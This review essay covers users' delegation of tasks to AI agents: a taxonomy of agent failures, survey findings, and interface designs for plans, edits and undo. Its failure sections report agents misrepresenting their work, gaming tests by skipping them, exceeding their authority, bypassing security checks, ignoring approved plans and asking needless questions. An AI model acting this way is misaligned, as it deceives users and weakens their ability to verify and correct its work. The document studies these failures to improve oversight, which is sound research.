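| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The user approved a plan, and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | The user wanted advice on a text, and the agent began rewriting it |
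| Social behaviour | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent gave out other customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped |

Several groups of complaints match the losses that users risk when they delegate. An agent that departs from an approved plan is unpredictable, and the plan gives users a false sense of predictability. In the experiment by He and colleagues, too, the agent often failed after producing a perfect plan. An agent that exceeds its authority takes control from the user. In that group, 276 complaints concerned agents that took serious steps without asking, and 81 concerned agents that asked when they should have continued. The more common complaint resembles the experience of the students who felt delegation regret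 when an agent emailed their professor.

Misrepresentation makes an agent's work harder to verify, because many users check the work by reading the agent's summary. In 679 of the failures, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. The user with the 15 files later found that the agent had defined a new function in one of them but never used it. Deceptive optimisation is rarer but in one respect worse, because it undermines the test the user relies on to check the work. For example, a customer-service agent judged by how fast it closed requests began to mark them as resolved before the customers had confirmed anything.

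The largest group, stopping and resources, has little to do with the quality of the result. It includes agents that keep running without making progress (15.4% of all failures), use far more computing than the job needs (9.1%), or stop before they finish (4.5%). An illustrator working in Photoshop knows when a job has stalled because the illustrator has stopped working, but someone who delegates the job and leaves finds out afterwards and may also have to pay for the computing it used.

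The classifier's precision was 0.95, meaning that 95% of the labels it attached were right. Its recall was 0.66, meaning that it found about two-thirds of the failures that people found. The researchers deliberately made it cautious because they wanted trustworthy examples more than a complete count. If both figures held for whole posts, the true number of posts with a failure would be about 6,300 (4,367 × 0.95 ÷ 0.66), just under 4% of the total.

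Even that figure is probably too low. Two researchers checked the classifier against 95 posts they had labelled by hand, but the classifier had already flagged 70 of these, and only 25 came from a random sample. If about 3% of posts describe a failure, 25 random posts will contain fewer than one on average. The recall figure therefore mostly measures how many labels the classifier missed in posts it had flagged, and barely measures how many failure posts it missed entirely.

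Even a better classifier would not show how often agents fail, because people tend to post about things that are annoying, costly or funny, such as an agent that apologises 64 times. Few people will post about an agent that did its job, and users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. The posts also don't correspond to a known number of tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. About 4.4% of the posts in the forum for Claude users described a failure, compared with 1.2% in LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers. Claude may fail its users more often, or people in LocalLLaMA may spend more of their time discussing hardware.

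Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while the share about stopping and resource use grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, and people then gave them longer jobs on which they could waste time and money. But a rise in one kind of complaint lowers the share of the others, so the fall doesn't prove that these failures became less common.

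### What people remember and what they notice

To find out how common the failures were, the researchers surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. All of them used agents often, and 45% were software engineers. The survey first asked about a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 people described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios for five categories, based on the Reddit posts, and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Every category had happened to at least one person.

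The difference between recall and recognition was clearest for excessive flattery and apology, which nobody mentioned unprompted but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced. Across the 23 categories, neither how often people recalled a failure nor how often it appeared on Reddit was related to how often people recognised it. Interviewers who simply ask professionals what goes wrong with agents will therefore get a short and unrepresentative list.

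Flattery and misplaced confidence were among the most common experiences. Deceptive optimisation, seen by four people out of 17, and agents exposing information, seen by one in 14, were among the least common. The researchers suspect that this is partly because some failures are easier to see than others. Users can see a flattering reply on the screen, but they don't see an agent bypass a security check. Failures that few people reported may therefore still happen often.

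Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). They rated bypassing security and acting without permission as both serious and hard to notice. If this pattern holds for real failures, a user supervising an agent would catch flattery but miss an unauthorised sub-agent.

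The ratings may overstate the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also considered it easier to notice and were more willing to delegate again. Part of the correlation may therefore come from imagination, because hidden dangers sound worse to people who haven't experienced them. However, the survey included only people who still used agents, so it may have missed those who gave up on agents after suffering real damage. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, too few to settle the question for any single category.

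Survey participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. Yet many Claude Code users turn off its permission requests altogether. This may be because an unnecessary question is a minor annoyance once but a serious one when repeated dozens of times in an afternoon. Survey participants rated a single scenario, while the users in the logs faced repeated requests.

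### How professionals keep control

The survey also asked what people did after a failure, and their answers describe supervision better than logs do. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, read through every changed line, discarded everything and made the small fix by hand. After that, the participant wrote explicit limits into each request and checked the changed lines every time before saving code to the project's permanent record, instead of relying on the agent's own account.

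After an agent kept enlarging the job, another participant now tells agents not to write any code until the two have agreed on the scope, sets limits on time and the number of attempts, and requires approval before the task grows. These rules are the constraints and the delegation boundary that Nielsen wants in a usable intent, and they come close to his run contract.

Mittal and colleagues sorted the longer-term remedies in such answers into types. Changing the instructions was the most common, at 36% of the remedies from people who had experienced the failure. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and to check its results by hand when it had misreported its work or gamed a test. Those who were only imagining a failure favoured restricting permissions, while those who had experienced one more often rewrote their instructions or checked more.

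Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply but the least certain to work, since many of the complaints on Reddit came from people whose agents had ignored their instructions. A permission setting works whether or not the agent understands the request, but the user has to know in advance what to forbid. Checking by hand works on any error the user can recognise, but it uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. One Reddit user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work themselves.

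Both participants rated their failure near the bottom of the seriousness scale and were willing to delegate again, even though both had thrown away finished work and one had redone it. Experienced users seem to treat this as normal. A survey that asks only how serious failures are will miss this wasted work.

### More delegation, different supervision

Usage logs show that more experienced users delegate more in Claude Code, where they use automatic approval more often, but less on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) found in February that Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to refine the work over several rounds. By Claude's own assessment, their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed than those of newer users with similar tasks.

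The two findings may reflect the same habit. People correct the system by sending another message on the chat website and by interrupting it in Claude Code, and experienced users do more of both. They may have learned to expect a correction or two, with the product determining how much work the system does before each one. Alternatively, people who like to hand over whole tasks may have left the chat website for Claude Code, so that the long-standing users who remain are those who prefer to iterate. In both reports, the experienced group contains only people who kept using the product, so neither can show whether any individual changed.

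In its June survey, Anthropic examined whether heavy delegators feel they are losing something. It linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Overall, 68% felt they learned more with AI, and the share was about the same among heavy and light delegators. Those who delegated more were also more likely to believe AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic cautions that skills can erode even while people report learning more, and the experiments on how well students and programmers understood delegated work lend some support to that caution. The survey also left out people who seldom use Claude, and only 12% of the linked respondents were women, who tended to delegate less.

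Anthropic sees its experienced users watching an agent and interrupting it, a style that depends on having one agent to watch. But Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. About 27% use "skills", reusable sets of instructions for complicated jobs, so that they do not have to restate their requirements each time. The heaviest users at OpenAI delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work at once.

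A person running three agents cannot follow each one closely, so more of the supervision has to happen before the work starts, through instructions and permissions, and after it ends, through review. Relying on the agents' own summaries for that review is risky, because such reports were false in about a tenth of the failures described on Reddit.

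## Design studies of interfaces that give control back

Most people who delegate to AI systems type their requests into a text box. Their loss of control, predictability and verifiability may come from stating an outcome instead of the steps, or only from stating it in a text box. Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the interface while keeping the model the same. If people can then steer or check the model more easily, the text box caused some of the loss.

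### Intent as a list the user can edit

In a chat, a user's wishes are scattered across messages, so someone who asked for a polite tone in the first message and a shorter text in the fourth can't see whether both still apply. *IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) presents a writing assistant that keeps these wishes in a panel beside the text.

The user types a request, such as one for a short article on photosynthesis. The system splits it into a goal and a list of smaller intents, like keeping the article concise, and adds some that the user did not mention but the task seems to need. The user can edit, delete or add intents. Some come with a slider, a set of options or tags, so the user can make the article slightly longer without having to describe how much. Pointing at an intent highlights the sentences it influenced. The user can also pin intents to keep them for the next round,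 and return to an earlier version of the text and its intents. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues found that most systems lack this kind of lasting, editable record.

Twelve people with experience of language models used it for one writing task and an ordinary chat assistant, also running on GPT-4o, for another. The tasks were to write a post explaining a scientific idea and an email applying for a job, with 20 minutes for each. Afterwards they labelled what they had been doing with each message.

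| Average per person | Chat assistant | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new wish | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Adjusted an existing wish | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Restated a wish the system had got wrong | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Removed a wish | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Went back to an earlier version | 3.42 | 0.92 |

People took about ten actions to steer the system with either interface (the sum of the first four rows), but in the chat they were repeating themselves in over 40% of those actions. One participant asked the chat assistant to change a single part, but it changed the whole text, so they had to go back and send the same request again.

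The labels somewhat favor the new interface. Kim and colleagues' software counted every slider movement as an adjustment, even when someone dragged the length slider down to correct an article that came out too long. Participants also returned to earlier versions less often, a result that doesn't depend on these labels, and they reported less effort and frustration. Only the writers rated their drafts, so the study can't show that the texts were better.

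The panel may also give writers preferences they did not have, for example by offering a slider for "ecological emphasis". This is how induced intents arise. In a separate check, 60 people judged the system's reading of sample prompts and rejected the proposed dimension as irrelevant in about 13% of their answers. Some could not tell what a formality of 4 meant, so although moving a slider is easier than writing a sentence, users still have to learn what its positions do.

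### Prompts as tools on the screen

*DirectGPT* (2023), an older prototype, gives users control over where a change happens. The user selects a word in a story and types "synonym", and only that word changes. The interface sends the model the passage with a blank in place of the selection, then inserts the model's reply into the blank. The rest of the story can't change, even if the model gets the request wrong, so the user doesn't have to reread it. Each prompt becomes a toolbar button that the user can apply to other words, and an undo button reverses one operation at a time.

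Twelve people with programming experience edited text, code and simple pictures with this interface and with a replica of ChatGPT. Both ran on GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Average per task | ChatGPT replica | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Prompts | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Words per prompt | 20 | 6 |
| Tasks that ran into the three-minute limit | 35% | 8% |

The old model probably widened the gap. When people asked the chat version to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes too. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but chat users would still have to check that nothing else had changed, which one participant called "basically impossible" for a long text. On code, where people can name the exact line or loop they mean, they judged their results about equally close to the target with both interfaces. Every task had a fixed target to reproduce, so the study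 did not test what happens when users are unsure what they want.

Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, extended the idea to generating images, where wishes are harder to put into words. They turned prompts into four kinds of on-screen tool:

- A fragment is a card holding one aspect of a prompt, such as "style: illustration", which the user can change or drag onto another picture.
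- A brush changes only the part of a picture that the user paints over. It can also pick up a style from an example, so the user doesn't have to name it.
- A lens is a frame that draws a scene around whatever the user places in it.
- A container shows four variations on a picture or a prompt.

A brush would have let Nielsen paint over the space suits he disliked without changing the red moons. Containers suit people who have not decided what they want. One participant said they help you "get a better idea of what you like".

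The evidence for these tools is weaker than for DirectGPT. Twelve people from one large organisation tried chat prompting and then the four tools, all in the same order, and wrote down what they liked and disliked. Riche and colleagues measured neither speed nor quality. All 12 praised being able to point at the part they meant, but they knew which interface was the researchers' own, so their criticisms may be more informative than their praise. One found that the tools needed many more interactions than typing a request, and another thought prompting was faster for getting exactly the desired result. The lens also lacks true reversibility, a basic property of direct manipulation. When the user removes a lens, the system regenerates the picture, which always comes out slightly different.

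### Showing the system's range

*GUIDE*, a tool for designers whose products generate their own screens, makes eight versions of a screen for each request. The designer picks the one closest to what they want and edits it with their usual drawing tools. The system learns from the edit, but one edit can have several meanings. A designer who turns a button green may want all buttons green or only that one. The system therefore writes four new versions of its style instructions, each based on a different reading of the edit, and uses all four in the next round. The designer's next choice shows which reading was closest.

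Twelve designers did this for two apps, making four screens for each. They then compared screens from their tuned system with screens from the untuned one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned version in 61.5% of the 239 comparisons that had a winner, where 50% would mean that tuning made no difference. Eight designers favoured their tuned system, one favoured the original and three were evenly split. This is a modest gain for about half an hour's work on each app, although the untuned system already had sample screens and an automatically written style guide. One designer repeatedly made an edit that the system never picked up.

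Eight samples show a system's usual behaviour better than its rare mistakes. If 5% of its screens have a fault, all eight will look fine about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). A designer would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and few people will look closely at 59 screens.

After release, a scoring model automatically chooses whichever of the eight versions it ranks highest. In the final round of the study, this model ranked the designer's choice above a rejected version about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A designer who releases such a product therefore delegates the drawing and part of the checking to a system whose rankings often differ from their own.

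### Plans that users can change

He et al. found that letting people edit an agent's plan before it starts did little to improve the results. The idea is still appealing. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that waits for its user to accept a plan, users who put in effort at the start should have less to do later and succeed more often.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft Excel agent that asks questions and then proposes at most seven steps of one sentence each, without technical detail. The user can rewrite, reorder or delete steps, or run only the first few. The agent can't change the workbook until the user presses a button. Twenty-four regular spreadsheet users did one task with this agent and a similar one with an agent that started work at once. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a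 holiday from a table of destinations.

People stated about the same number of separate requirements with both agents, but at different times. With the agent that started at once, they stated 41% of their requirements after seeing its changes, compared with 14% when they planned first. Tasks took 10.4 minutes with planning and 8.8 without. The finished workbooks had similar contents, and people were about equally satisfied with them.

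Most participants nevertheless preferred to plan, especially when they were making something new. Only two edited the plan on the screen, but 14 praised being able to, which Kumar and colleagues call "control without action". Valuing a control without using it can be reasonable, as with a train's emergency brake, but it can also be false comfort. People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 14 of the 24 accepted its first plan unchanged, so the agent's questions and plans may have shaped the workbooks more than the participants' own ideas about what mattered. Kumar and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. Only the planning version came with a demonstration of its buttons.

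A plan may be more useful once something has gone wrong. For *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, and that keeps its plan visible while it works. If the agent fills in the wrong field, the user can edit the remaining steps, type a correction or mark the right spot on a picture of the screen. The agent keeps its completed work, whereas a new prompt may make it start over.

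The agent completed 12 of 38 difficult tasks alone. The researchers reran the other 26 with a person stepping in about twice per task, and 17 succeeded fully, for a total of 29. Six more improved in part. The people who stepped in were experts, so ordinary users would probably succeed on fewer tasks. Agents' results also vary from run to run, so some of the 26 might have gone better on a second attempt without help.

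### Reports and undo

Even a good plan leaves out much of what the agent goes on to do. Nielsen wants the agent to provide a report afterwards, which he calls a receipt, listing its assumptions as well as its changes. The assumptions may be the most useful part. If the shopkeeper's receipt had included the line "same name and address means same customer", it would have pointed to both kinds of error, the deleted sons and the customers who had moved house. Only a full list of decisions, though, would show which entries were wrong.

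Agents sometimes misreport their work, so it is safer for the software to record their actions than for the agents to write the receipt from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such a log, with an undo button beside every reversible action, and regular saved copies to return to. It also recommends a trial run that shows the expected changes before any are made.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has learned from what it has done to the world. A system can always make the agent forget something by trimming its record of the conversation, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into four classes, which the shop can illustrate.

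| Class | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Putting back a deleted entry from a saved copy |
| Compensation | Refunding a customer whom the agent charged by mistake |
| Difficult recovery | Rebuilding a lost entry from old invoices |
| Irreversible | Unsending an email that a customer has read |

*Can You Undo It?* concludes that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act freely. The system must have kept the earlier state, have the authority to restore it, and use a method that someone has verified. It must also protect later work. Suppose the agent cleans the customer list on Monday and the shopkeeper discovers on Friday that the sons are missing. Restoring the copy from before the cleaning brings the sons back, but it erases every customer who has joined since.

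Undo also depends on the user noticing the error. DirectGPT's users saw each change as it happened and could reverse it at once, but a shopkeeper who sees only the expected total of 376 has no reason to undo anything.

### Nielsen's three layers

Nielsen's *Intent by Discovery* combines most of these devices in a single proposed design, though he presents no tests of it. On the top layer, the intent surface, the user states an outcome by typing, speaking or showing the system something. The system may also use the user's calendar or screen to guess what they want, then ask them to confirm it.

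The middle layer, the orchestration surface, shows the plan, the sources behind it and the other people it will affect. It asks for consent before important actions and provides the receipt afterwards. The bottom layer keeps familiar buttons and editing tools for small corrections and emergencies. Nielsen expects people to handle plans as they once handled files, for example by dragging a step from "later" to "now".

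The plans in Excel and PLOVER resemble the middle layer, and the brushes in *AI-Instruments* resemble the bottom one. Studies of these systems therefore offer some evidence about those two layers, but none about the whole arrangement.

Nielsen also proposes new measures of interface quality. Time on task is not very informative when a user types one sentence and the agent works for hours. He would instead measure how long users take to correct a misunderstanding ("time to correct") and how quickly and accurately they can verify a result. He would also distinguish users' slips from the system's misreadings, and check whether people rely on the system too much or too little.

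Time to correct doesn't capture whether users notice an error, because they can't start correcting it until they do. A fair test would plant known errors in the results and count how many of them users find, which is closer to Nielsen's measure of verification.

For high-stakes actions, he wants designers to slow people down. An agent that proposes to move $500 should ask about each action separately instead of offering an "Approve All" button, impose a short delay such as a three-second countdown, and highlight where its information came from. The amount of friction should depend on whether the user can reverse the action and on who the user is, since $500 matters more to a household than to a large company. He also wants agents to earn more autonomy in stages, starting with drafts and moving on to low-risk actions before anything that other people will see.

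Some of these proposals conflict with other evidence. A countdown delays the click but doesn't make anyone read, and Claude Code users easily fall into approving by habit. Giving an agent more freedom as its record improves leaves its supervisor with less practice, the problem Bainbridge described. Nielsen also suggests colour-coding an agent's confidence so that people know where to look, but in the Princeton tests the most accurate agent's confidence ratings were barely better than chance, so colours based on them would send users to the wrong places.

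### Written specifications

Users can also regain control without any new interface, by writing more. Programmers sometimes give a coding agent pages of requirements that cover the features, the database, the layout of the files and the tests the program must pass. The shopkeeper could do the same on a smaller scale:

> Two entries are the same customer if the names match and the phone number or email address also matches. If only the names match, keep both and list them for me. Keep the older entry and copy the newer address into it. Move the other entry to a separate sheet, and delete nothing.

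The first sentence defines the result, much as a condition in an SQL query does. The last two prescribe steps. So the shopkeeper now specifies some of the "how", but only the decisions. The agent still does all the searching, comparing and copying, and the same four sentences would work for 3,000 pairs. A programmer could call the whole text a statement of "what", as Leavenworth and Sammet would have predicted, but the shopkeeper has done much of the thinking that "remove the duplicates" was meant to avoid.

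To write it, the shopkeeper has to foresee the sons and the customers who moved, and people often learn such things only by doing the job. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people building their own spreadsheets discovered their requirements as they worked. A failed first attempt may therefore be the easiest way to get to a good specification, as long as it does no damage.

Models also follow long specifications less reliably, as Yang and colleagues found, and *GUIDE* adds that a system may misread even a complete one. Stating only what the model would otherwise miss works better, but people can do that only if they can predict what that is.

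An agent can write the specification instead. In the planning modes of coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, the agent and the programmer work out a plan, including the technical approach, before the agent changes any code. The user still has to judge the specification, and it is hard to notice what is missing from a document that someone else wrote. The user also skips restating the requirements, a step that seemed to help Balepur and colleagues' students understand their own programs.

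### What control costs

One objection to all these designs is that people delegate to save effort, and every control adds some back. The planners in Excel spent 18% more time on workbooks that were no better. One of them said of planning with an AI, "I might as well just do that myself." Three of the designers who tested *GUIDE* would rather have typed another prompt than corrected the screens by hand.

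The objection is weaker against IntentFlow and DirectGPT, whose users reported less effort or finished sooner. Those designs replaced work that people were already doing, such as retyping a request or describing which word they meant. Planning adds a stage before the work begins, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough trouble later, and a 15-minute spreadsheet task may not involve much trouble.

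Defenders of control can also reply that users need more of it for some tasks than for others. Venkatesan and colleagues think short, routine or low-risk tasks can often run without supervision. They would reserve supervision for long jobs in which errors spread unnoticed and starting again would waste a lot of work.

Simple arithmetic shows where a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a step is wrong, *d* the chance that the user notices the error when checking, *h* the harm if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when *p* × *d* × *h* is greater than *c*, or

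*h* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

Suppose one step in 100 is wrong, a check takes one minute, and the user catches 80% of errors. The check is worth making only if the harm from an uncaught error, *h*, is equivalent to losing more than 1/(0.01 × 0.8) = 125 minutes of the user's time. Misnaming a file does far less harm than that, but emailing one customer's invoice to another may do more. If an action is easy to undo and its errors are easy to spot, *h* is small and the agent can usually go ahead without a check.

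To apply the rule, someone has to decide which actions are dangerous, and that can create work too. *Can You Undo It?* tested a policy based partly on how far an action's effects could reach, using recorded agent actions. The policy covered more of the cases it was meant to catch, but it also led to slightly more approval requests for harmless actions.

The user's attention, *d*, also depends on the number of checks. If the user approves so many requests that they catch only 10% of errors, the threshold in the example rises from 125 minutes to 1,000, and few checks are still worth the minute they take. An agent that asks about five actions a day may therefore protect its user better than one that asks about 200.
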